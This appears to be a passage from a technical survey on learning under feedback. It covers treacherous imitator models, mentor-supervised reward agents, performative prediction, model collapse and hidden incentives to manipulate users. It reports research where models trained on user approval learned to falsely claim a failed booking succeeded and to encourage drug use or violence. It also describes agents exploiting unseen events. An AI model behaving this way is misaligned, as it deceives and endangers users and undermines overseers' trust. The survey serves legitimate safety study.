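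Cohen and his critic disagree about that ratio. If the shortest treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, its prior is about 10³⁰ times larger, and there may be a similar number of treacherous models to eliminate. Cohen expects the correct model to be simpler, since a treacherous model must both predict the demonstrator and determine when to deceive. His critic answers that a program that derives a description of a human may be shorter than the description itself. Neither side has a proof, and the theorem doesn't settle the question because it assumes a value for the prior.

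A further objection is that developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which typically produces one network and no list of plausible alternatives. They could train several and ask for help when the networks disagree, but networks trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Cohen agrees and claims a solution only for idealised Bayesian learners.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

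Commenters also objected that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can improve on the imitator, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary Bayesian imitator only weakly restrains the agent in new situations. One of the imitator's theories is that the demonstrator acts normally until some event that has never happened, and then does whatever earns the most reward. No past data contradict this theory. If the exception takes 50 bits to describe, an agent can follow it with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 50 bits, however long it runs. An imitator that asks for help avoids this problem in theory, because the KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent might take an action that even one plausible model rules out. But computing such an imitator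 exactly is intractable.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, apply Bayesian caution directly to an agent that maximises reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers theories in which rewards can be as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but could reduce them a lot. If its expected average future reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 100, a 2% chance of a permanent reward of −100 is enough to trigger this, even if the other 98% is a permanent reward of 1.

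The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from its behaviour. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, but learning can take a long time. If the agent values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, the schedule in the theorem gives the mentor about 70% of the steps around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion. Under the safety theorem, the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. The theorem doesn't cover harms that need a long description, and it still requires a positive prior on the true environment.

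## Performative prediction

The Bayesian guarantees let the data depend on the learner's actions, provided some theory on the learner's list describes this dependence correctly. Research on *performative prediction* instead makes the dependence part of the definition of risk. A prediction is performative if publishing it, or acting on it, changes the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that it is no longer the fastest. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a model rates a loan applicant as risky and the bank therefore charges more interest, the applicant becomes more likely to default.

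The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, when he argued that any widely read economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a forecast can come true even when everyone has read it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts their argument. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is plotted against the forecast. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

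### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into learning theory. Its *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys the model θ. The *performative risk* of θ is its expected loss on D(θ). While θ stays in use, the examples are i.i.d. draws from D(θ), so Hoeffding's inequality still applies. The i.i.d. assumption fails when the developer replaces θ with another model, because the distribution then changes.

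The basic theory assumes that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it. Later extensions let the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one.

Suppose a model publishes a forecast θ, the probability that a bank will fail this year, and gives the same forecast for each of many similar banks. Depositors who read a high forecast withdraw their money, so each bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8θ. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When banks fail with probability p, a forecast θ has an expected loss of

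(θ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when p is 0.5.

A developer who notices that the data have changed will usually retrain. *Repeated retraining* means deploying a model, collecting data while it is in use, deploying the model with the lowest risk on those data, and so on. For a fixed p, the best forecast is p, so retraining turns each forecast θ into 0.1 + 0.8θ. A first forecast of 90% becomes 82%, then 75.6%, then 70.5%. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, and after 17 rounds it is within one percentage point.

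### Stable and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the data that deploying the first one produces. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. In the example, the only stable forecast is 50%, and half the banks do fail when that is the forecast.

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data that it would produce itself. Substituting p = 0.1 + 0.8θ into the loss gives

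performative risk = 0.25 − 0.6(θ − 0.5)².

The stable forecast therefore has a loss of 0.25, the worst possible value. A forecast of 100% has a loss of 0.10. It causes 90% of the banks to fail, so it is off by ten points, which adds 0.01. But failures are so predictable that the second term falls from 0.25 to 0.09. By symmetry, a forecast of 0% also has a loss of 0.10.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the current data better, and *steering* means changing the data into something easier to predict. If the current forecast is 50%, switching to 100% would raise the loss on the current data from 0.25 to 0.50. The resulting change in the data would then lower the loss by 0.40, to 0.10, so all the benefit comes from steering.

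An optimal model can therefore manipulate the outcome, even if its loss measures only accuracy. Squared loss gives forecasts of 0% and 100% the same score, although one saves most of the banks and the other ruins them. The effect is subtler in a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, where the forecast has a weaker influence on the outcome. With a base probability of 60% and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable forecast is 62.5%, and the event then happens 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the event then happens only 63.3% of the time. The optimal forecast is slightly too high because raising it makes the outcome more predictable.

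Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can collect data under the current model and check whether another model fits them better. The same data usually don't show how another model would do after its own deployment. Data from ten thousand banks observed under the 50% forecast would confirm that 50% is the right forecast, but would give no sign that a loss of 0.10 was possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

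### When retraining converges

Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

- The *curvature* γ of the loss. For every example, the gradient of the loss (its slope in θ) changes by at least γ for each unit that θ moves.
- The *smoothness* β. Moving an example by one unit changes this gradient by at most β.
- The *sensitivity* L of the distribution map. Changing θ by one unit moves the data by at most L in *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

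For squared loss, the gradient is 2(θ − y), where y is the outcome, so γ and β are both 2. Raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the failure rate by 0.08, so L is 0.8.

Let ρ = Lβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let a be the best model on D(θ) and b the best model on D(φ), and suppose for simplicity that neither lies on the edge of the permitted range.

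1. On D(θ), the average gradient is zero at a. By the curvature condition, its length at b is at least γ‖a − b‖.
2. On D(φ), the average gradient at b is zero. The gradient at b on D(θ) therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two distributions. They are at most L‖θ − φ‖ apart, so by the smoothness condition this gradient has a length of at most βL‖θ − φ‖.
3. Together these give γ‖a − b‖ ≤ βL‖θ − φ‖, and hence ‖a − b‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.
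4. Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that does this with ρ below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map converges to it.

In the bank example ρ is 0.8, which matches the fifth of the distance that each round removed.

Weak feedback also keeps stable models close to optimal ones. If moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most K, every stable model is within 2KL/γ of every optimal one. For the banks, K = 1, so the limit is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a weak guarantee. With L = 0.05, the limit would be 0.05.

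Even when the condition for convergence holds, the stable model can be the worst one. Suppose banks fail with probability (1 − L)/2 + Lθ, so that a forecast of 50% remains stable for any L. The performative risk is then 0.25 + (1 − 2L)(θ − 0.5)². For L below 0.5, the stable forecast is also optimal. For L between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges to 50%, but every other forecast has a lower performative risk. Convergence therefore means that the updates will stop, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the result is accurate or harmless.

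### Why each condition is needed

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can oscillate forever even when feedback is weak. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = Lθ for a small L > 0, and let the loss be yθ. If the first model is θ = 0.01, then y is slightly positive and the best response is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is 1, then −1 again, and retraining never reaches the stable model at θ = 0.

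A loss that isn't smooth can have the same effect. Suppose the loss is (θ − s)², where s is 1 if a measurement y is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If y = 0.5 + L(θ − 0.5), then any θ above 0.5 gives s = 0 and any other θ gives s = 1. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, however small L is, because a tiny change in y across 0.5 reverses the gradient.

If the loss is well behaved but ρ is 1, the updates may stay the same size forever. This happens when banks with a forecast failure probability of θ actually fail with probability 1 − θ, perhaps because regulators rescue those with bad forecasts. Retraining then changes a 90% forecast to 10% and back to 90%, although a 50% forecast is stable.

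The sensitivity condition also rules out distribution maps with jumps, which are common because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Data from public schools in Wisconsin show a jump in graduation rates at such a cutoff.

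Suppose similar students graduate with probability 70% if they get help and 40% if they don't, and the school helps those with a forecast below 50%. If the forecast is 40%, the school helps them and 70% graduate. Retraining then raises the forecast to 70%, the school stops helping, and the graduation rate falls to 40%. No single forecast is stable, because any forecast below 50% leads to a graduation rate of 70% and any other forecast leads to 40%. Simon's argument fails here because the curve of graduation rate against forecast jumps over the diagonal at 50%.

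### Strong feedback

When the distribution map is continuous, the loss is convex and the range of models is bounded, a stable model exists even if ρ is large. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is *PPAD-complete* when ρ can be slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm. The problem remains hard even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

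How far above 1 ρ must be for this to happen depends on the required accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.001, the hardness proof covers problems with ρ up to about 1.07. Efficient methods exist when ρ is very close to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give one that works when ρ exceeds 1 by up to about the fourth power of the required accuracy.

These results concern the worst case for models with many parameters, where the number of retraining steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whichever algorithm the developer uses to choose models to try. With a single parameter, as in the bank example, a developer can search the range directly. Adding a penalty to the loss increases its curvature and can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may also remove the equilibria that mattered in the original problem.

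Feedback can become strong when several models affect one another's data, as competing navigation apps do. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) replaces ρ with a matrix of influences among the models. Retraining converges to a unique stable combination if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Suppose each of two models has an influence of 0.5 on itself and 0.6 on the other. Either model would converge if the other stayed fixed, but the spectral radius for the pair is 1.1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence when both retrain.

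### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness results by letting the developer use several models at random. A *mixture* is a probability distribution over models, and each case gets a prediction from one model drawn from it. The mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produced. Any online learner with low regret leads to such a mixture, whatever the distribution map:

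1. In each round t, deploy the learner's current model θₜ, draw an example from D(θₜ), and give the learner the loss on this example. Regret bounds permit this, because they hold even if an adversary picks the loss after seeing θₜ.
2. Over T rounds, the learner's total loss is then at most its regret above that of any fixed model on the same examples.
3. The learner fixed θₜ before anyone drew the example. The loss on the example is therefore right on average for D(θₜ), both for θₜ and for the fixed model.
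4. Dividing by T shows that, averaged over the random examples, an equal mixture of θ₁ to θ_T is within regret/T of being stable.

The proof doesn't use continuity, so it also works for the school. One suitable learner retrains on all the data so far, so here it forecasts the average of all past outcomes. The average tends to rise when the forecast is below 50%, because the school then helps, and to fall when the forecast is above 50%. The forecasts gather around 50%, with about a third just below it and the rest at or just above it. The pooled graduation rate is then 70%/3 + 2 × 40%/3 = 50%, so no fixed forecast does better. For this loss, the general bound on the remaining gap after T rounds is (1 + ln T)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

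When the model is retrained on only the latest data, its forecast never converges. It alternates between 40% and 70%, with an average loss of 0.315, while a fixed forecast of 55% would have had a loss of 0.2475 on the same data. This matters in practice, since developers often discard old data precisely because the distribution has changed.

The mixtures also improve on earlier finite-sample results. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for retraining on the latest data requires a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the data's dimension. With ten dimensions, a sensitivity of 0.25 and a target distance of 0.1 from the stable model, their formula gives around 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants. The regret-based method needs only one sample per round, but its guarantee concerns the loss of a mixture, not the distance to any particular model.

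The drawback is a weaker notion of stability, which can include steering. Suppose the bank forecaster tosses a coin each year to decide whether to publish 0% or 100% for every bank. Its loss is 0.10 either way. On the pooled data half the banks fail, so the best fixed forecast is 50%, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture easily passes the stability test, although it ruins most of the banks every other year on average. The test has the same flaw as ordinary regret, because it compares forecasts on the data that the deployed models produced.

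The method also needs a convex loss, because without one every mixture can be far from stable. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1, the outcome always equals the prediction, and the loss is 1 minus the squared distance between them. The loss is then always 1, but for any mixture, at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 would have had an average loss of at most 0.75 on the same data. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

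### Fewer deployments

With a general convex loss, the method based on regret may need about a million deployments to reach an accuracy of 0.001. A large social media company can collect hundreds of thousands of examples a day but may release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the accuracy. For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is around 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better when ε is below 1/d.

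Their algorithm deploys a model, collects a batch of examples and estimates the average gradient. It then discards the models on the side the gradient points towards and picks the next model from the remaining region. Once this region is small enough, it computes the mixture's weights from the recorded gradients, without further deployments.

With one parameter, this amounts to repeated halving. At the school, a forecast of 50% is too high, because only 40% graduate. The next forecast, 25%, is too low, as are 37.5%, 43.75% and every later forecast. After ten deployments, the latest forecast is within 0.1 points of 50%. A mixture of the latest forecast, with a weight of about one third, and the original 50% forecast, with the remaining weight, is almost stable.

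The algorithm guarantees a stricter form of stability. This condition uses the gradient at each deployed model to make a linear estimate of the benefit of switching to another model. For a convex loss, the estimate is never smaller than the true reduction in loss on the same data. By this measure, the forecaster who tosses a coin could gain 0.1 by switching to 50%, so that mixture no longer counts as stable and the condition excludes at least this kind of steering.

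If ρ is at most 1 and the loss has curvature, the average of the models in such a mixture is also a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining may alternate forever. For example, when banks fail with probability 1 − θ, the method leads to the 50% forecast that retraining missed. With strong feedback, the developer generally has to keep the mixture, and people with identical records may then get different predictions, which a school or bank could find hard to defend.

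### Signals that don't depend on the model

A different approach to strong feedback assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model at all. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Suppose the average watch time of a video x is

s(x) + b f(x),

where s(x) is the *stable signal*, such as the video's quality, f(x) is the predicted watch time, and b is the strength of the feedback. The feedback exists because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The developer retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new prediction:

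new f(x) = ( s(x) + b f(x) ) / (1 + δ).

It doesn't matter how deployment changes the frequency of each video, as long as the model is flexible enough to fit each video separately and no video disappears from the data.

Take two videos with stable signals of 1 and 2 minutes and a feedback strength of b = 2, so that each predicted minute adds two minutes of viewing. The first model ranks them in the wrong order and predicts 10 minutes for the worse video and 4 for the better one. Retraining with and without a penalty then gives these predictions:

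| Round | Worse video, δ = 0 | Better video, δ = 0 | Worse video, δ = 3 | Better video, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 5.25 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 43 | 22 | 2.88 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 87 | 46 | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 175 | 94 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow indefinitely and the worse video stays ranked first. With it, each round halves the predictions' distance from their limits, and the ranking is correct from the fourth round on. In general, the predictions converge to s(x)/(1 + δ − b) whenever |b| < 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes them converge however strong the feedback is, provided it is equally strong for every video.

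At the limit, the predictions rank the two videos correctly but are too low. People watch them for 2 and 4 minutes, four times as long as predicted. A forecaster who needs the right numbers has to undo the penalty, and Hardt shows how to do this from two retraining steps. In the bank example, where there is no penalty, the forecast moved from 0.9 to 0.82 to 0.756. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so the feedback strength is 0.8. The stable signal is 0.82 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1, and the stable forecast is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Two steps are therefore enough to calculate the limit without retraining until the forecast settles, but only if the signal and the feedback stay constant.

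For the videos, the same calculation gives stable predictions of −1 and −2 minutes. They satisfy the stability equation, but watch times can't be negative, and the predictions put the videos in the wrong order. When feedback is this strong, a developer is better off with the penalised ranking than with the stable model of the original loss.

A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive feedback, unless the predictions start in exactly the opposite direction. If clicks depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, the error, measured as the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the stable signal, shrinks by at least 10% each round, so reducing it a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds.

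The result depends heavily on the two videos having equal feedback. Suppose the better video keeps b = 2, but sensational content raises b for the worse one to 3.5. With δ = 3, both predictions still converge, but to 1 minute for the better video and 2 minutes for the worse one, so the ranking is permanently wrong. The stable signal may also differ from what the developer values. If people click on misleading headlines wherever the platform puts them, the signal that retraining finds includes that attraction.

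### When the sample reacts too

Most of these results describe how a whole population responds to a model. Developers usually try a model on a sample first, and the people in that sample may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how misleading such a trial can be.

In the worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast that each of 10,000 banks in one region has a 100% chance of failing. Depositors there believe it, 90% of the banks fail, and the measured loss is 0.10. When the developer publishes the same forecast for banks nationwide, the government rescues most of them, only 10% fail, and the loss is 0.90. A larger trial would make the estimate of 0.10 more precise without bringing it closer to 0.90.

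The damage is limited if few people react. Suppose a fixed model has losses between 0 and 1, and its predictions change the data of a share r of the sample and a share s of the population. By the total variation bound, the reactions can lower the average loss on the sample by at most r and raise the risk in the population by at most s. The trial can then understate the risk by up to r + s beyond the usual sampling margin. If 3% react in each group, this adds up to 6 percentage points.

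Rodemann and colleagues prove more general bounds, which also cover models retrained on a sample that has already reacted. For such a model, one term grows with the share of the sample that changes in each round. More data don't remove this term unless that share tends to zero. It also contains a factor

(gᵀ⁻¹ − 1) / (g − 1),

where T is the number of times the developer has trained the model, and g combines how strongly the data react to the model with how strongly the model reacts to the data. For g = 0.5 the factor never exceeds 2. For g = 1.5 it is 1 after the second training and about 75 after the tenth.

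Records from the German Federal Employment Agency illustrate the bounds. Job centres can use a model to predict who will stay unemployed for long and give those people training, which is meant to make the predictions wrong. Of 60,147 people in the sample who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. For a model refitted after these changes, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the population error exceeds the training error by at most 0.3. This is a large margin, because the error is measured in log loss and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.69. Sampling accounts for only 0.01 of the margin, and the 3% who changed account for the other 0.29.

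The study's records contain no predictions, so Rodemann and colleagues treated the observed changes as if a model had caused them, and they described the exercise as an illustration. In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, they simulated an agency that trains between 1% and 50% of job seekers, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone who received training found work. The bound on the gap between sample and population rose as the agency trained more people.

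They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Their evidence is a rising upper bound, which doesn't show that the actual errors rose. The bound must also allow for any reaction of a given size, because it assumes very little about how people respond. An agency that assigned some of its training at random could estimate the effect directly and would have less need for a worst-case bound.

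For developers who lack such knowledge, Rodemann and colleagues recommend deploying the first model, trained before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest bound. The later rounds on the sample still help estimate what share of the population will react. Suppose 1%, 2% and 6% of a sample of 10,000 people react in three successive rounds. An estimate from the worst round alone puts the population's response rate below 6.4% with 95% confidence, while their pooled estimate puts it below 3.2%. Pooling is reasonable if the rounds differ by chance, but the lower figure is too optimistic if the response is growing because each new model provokes more people.

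## Language models trained on data they have influenced

Many theorems about performative prediction need conditions, such as a convex loss, that language models don't meet, so how these models behave under feedback is largely an empirical question. They influence their own training data mainly by writing text that later models learn from and by affecting the users whose reactions developers use as a reward.

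### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model learns the exact frequency of every word in a corpus of 10,000 words, then generates a new corpus of the same length by drawing each word independently at those frequencies. The next model learns from the new corpus alone and generates another in the same way, and so on. A word that occurs once in the original has a 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, chance of being absent from the first generated corpus. If it is absent, the next model learns a frequency of zero for it, so neither that model nor any later one can generate the word.

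The expected number of times a word occurs stays the same from round to round. But a word can recover from one occurrence and not from none, so more and more words disappear. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive a formula for how fast this happens. It gives these approximate chances that a word has disappeared:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
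|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 38% |

A word disappears after a time roughly proportional to its initial frequency, so relatively common words would last a very long time. Each corpus is an i.i.d. sample from the model that generated it, and Hoeffding's inequality holds in every round. The errors still add up because each model is fitted to the previous model's text, never to the original.

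Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process *model collapse*. In early collapse rare cases disappear, and in late collapse little variety remains. Besides sampling error, they say collapse can occur because the model cannot represent the data or because training does not find the best fit.

Text-generation settings can remove rare cases much faster, as *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points out. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, a model raises every probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a question has two answers with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the rarer one makes up 0.14% of the generated answers. If the next model learns these frequencies and also generates text at 0.7, the share falls to about 0.008%, regardless of the size of the corpus.

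Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then training each later version on text generated by the previous one. Predictions of real text got worse over the rounds when the researchers kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it. The models generated text using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so the set-up itself favoured common text.

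### What real data change

Hardt applies his stable-signal argument to this loop, with human text as the signal. If a share λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the difference between the model's probabilities and the human ones by λ. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the first model never gives an answer that people give 1% of the time. The second model gives it 0.1% of the time, and after 22 rounds the model gives it 0.9% of the time. Fresh human text can therefore restore answers that a model has stopped giving.

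The share of human text can shrink towards zero over the rounds and still eventually remove the whole difference, provided the shares of all the rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't, and they only halve the difference.

Developers often keep old data, which slows the recovery because the first model's mistakes stay in the pool. If every round adds one part human text and nine parts generated text to the pool, the difference after t rounds is on the order of t^(−0.1). Ignoring constants, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion rounds, compared with 22 when each round's data replaces the old data.

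Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data in each round, so it leaves out the sampling error that caused the losses in the table. Keeping old data helps against that error. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove this for linear regression, starting from real data. A simplified calculation shows why:

1. If each round's generated data replace the previous data, every round adds the same amount to the expected squared error. After 100 rounds, the total is 100 times the error from one round.
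2. If the data accumulate, the batch added in round i is only 1/i of the pool. Its random error moves the fitted model by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.
3. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total stays below 1.65 times the error from one round, even when real data make up only 1% of the pool.

If a growing corpus contains no real data, the error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 5.2 after 100 rounds and has no limit.

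Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch in every round. Loss on test text rose when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when the new data was added to it. However, the "real" text consisted of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether models stay close to their original data and gives little evidence about whether they would preserve the variety of human writing. In image models trained on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

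Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the error is bounded, the final model does worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Dohmatob and colleagues proved a stricter kind of collapse, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. An error that levels off above its original value could count as collapse under this stricter definition but not under Gerstgrasser's. *Position* (2025) therefore asks researchers to state which kind of deterioration they mean.

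*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of human data don't stop collapse, and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. In Hardt's theorem a small share is enough, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training in every round, so the two claims don't contradict each other.

### Recent experiments

Some of the fastest collapses in experiments may come from a flaw in how researchers generated the text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose each word, vLLM gives every word in the vocabulary a random number and picks the word with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a developer sets a single random seed for a batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers. The texts are then no longer independent, although each is still a correct draw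 from the model.

Suppose a word has a 1% probability at the same position in every text, and its random number there is 0.01. By Liu and Han's formula, the word appears at that position in about 37% of the texts. If training on these texts raises its probability to 10% and the developer reuses the seed, it appears there in about 91% of the next batch. Each further round with the same seed reinforces the word's chance advantage.

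Liu and Han tested eight models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the current model continued excerpts from Wikipedia, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the resulting texts. When they used the same seed for every text, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of seven models fell to between 4.5% and 38% by the third round. When each text had its own seed, the share stayed at 98% or above. With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted only slowly, but the other three became incoherent. The diversity measure did not detect this because each text was incoherent in a different way.

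Liu and Han found the same use of seeds in the code of a published study of model collapse. In one round of the study's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. They did not test how much this affected the study's conclusions, or how many other reports of rapid collapse have the same flaw. Their result casts doubt on the speed of collapse in such reports, but not on the gradual loss that the resampling example predicts.

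In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) found experimentally that the share of generated text in the training data mattered more than the variety of that text. Chains of GPT-2 models deteriorated more as this share rose, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in their output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Taking the generated text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was generated, but not when half was real.

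Generated text can also make training more efficient. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone had no such advantage, and invented textbooks alone did notably worse, probably because a rephrased page keeps much of the information in the human original, while an invented textbook depends more on what the generator already knows.

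This study is much closer to how commercial models are trained, but it covers only one round. The experiments with many rounds used far smaller datasets and left out much of what happens between one commercial model and the next, such as people choosing which generated texts to publish. A sudden collapse seems unlikely while developers keep adding human text. A gradual disappearance of rare cases is more plausible and harder to notice, because those cases barely affect the average loss. Test prompts written by the same kind of model would probably omit them too.

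### Rewards from users' reactions

Training on user feedback favours any change in the users that raises the reward, whereas a model isn't rewarded for losing rare words. Suppose a news service predicts which articles people will click. It is right 90% of the time for half its users and 60% of the time for the other half, so its accuracy is 75%. If the second group leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, although the predictions haven't improved for anyone. The service could also make its users' interests more predictable, or persuade them to give higher ratings for the same quality.

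Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner influences its future data to make prediction easier. In their simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, with squared error as the loss, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is certain to be zero at the next step. Predicting more than 0.5 therefore adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now but makes a later prediction easier.

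Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make their future data easier, because gradient descent only reduces the current loss. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to make its future data easier gets a better score, so the procedure copies it. With large populations, the learners often came to influence their data in this way, although the loss function hadn't changed.

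A second test used a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The learners were supposed to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should not have cooperated. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also produced it in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. In those runs, the learner usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for cooperating in the previous round.

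Moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step mostly solved the problem in these tests, because another learner then received the benefit. It did not work well in a simulated news service. There, showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked the articles came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

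Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so its results don't indicate how large they are in real services. The simulation does show that choosing between learners can reward influence even when each learner's training does not. A company makes a similar choice when it compares versions of a chatbot by how many users return after a month.

### Training on simulated and real ratings

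In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on approval from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In repeated rounds, they trained it to give answers more like those rated well and less like those rated badly.

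Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they rated the conversation before discovering the error. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded encouragement. This is reward over-optimisation, as with learned reward models, but the assistant also had information about the person who would rate it.

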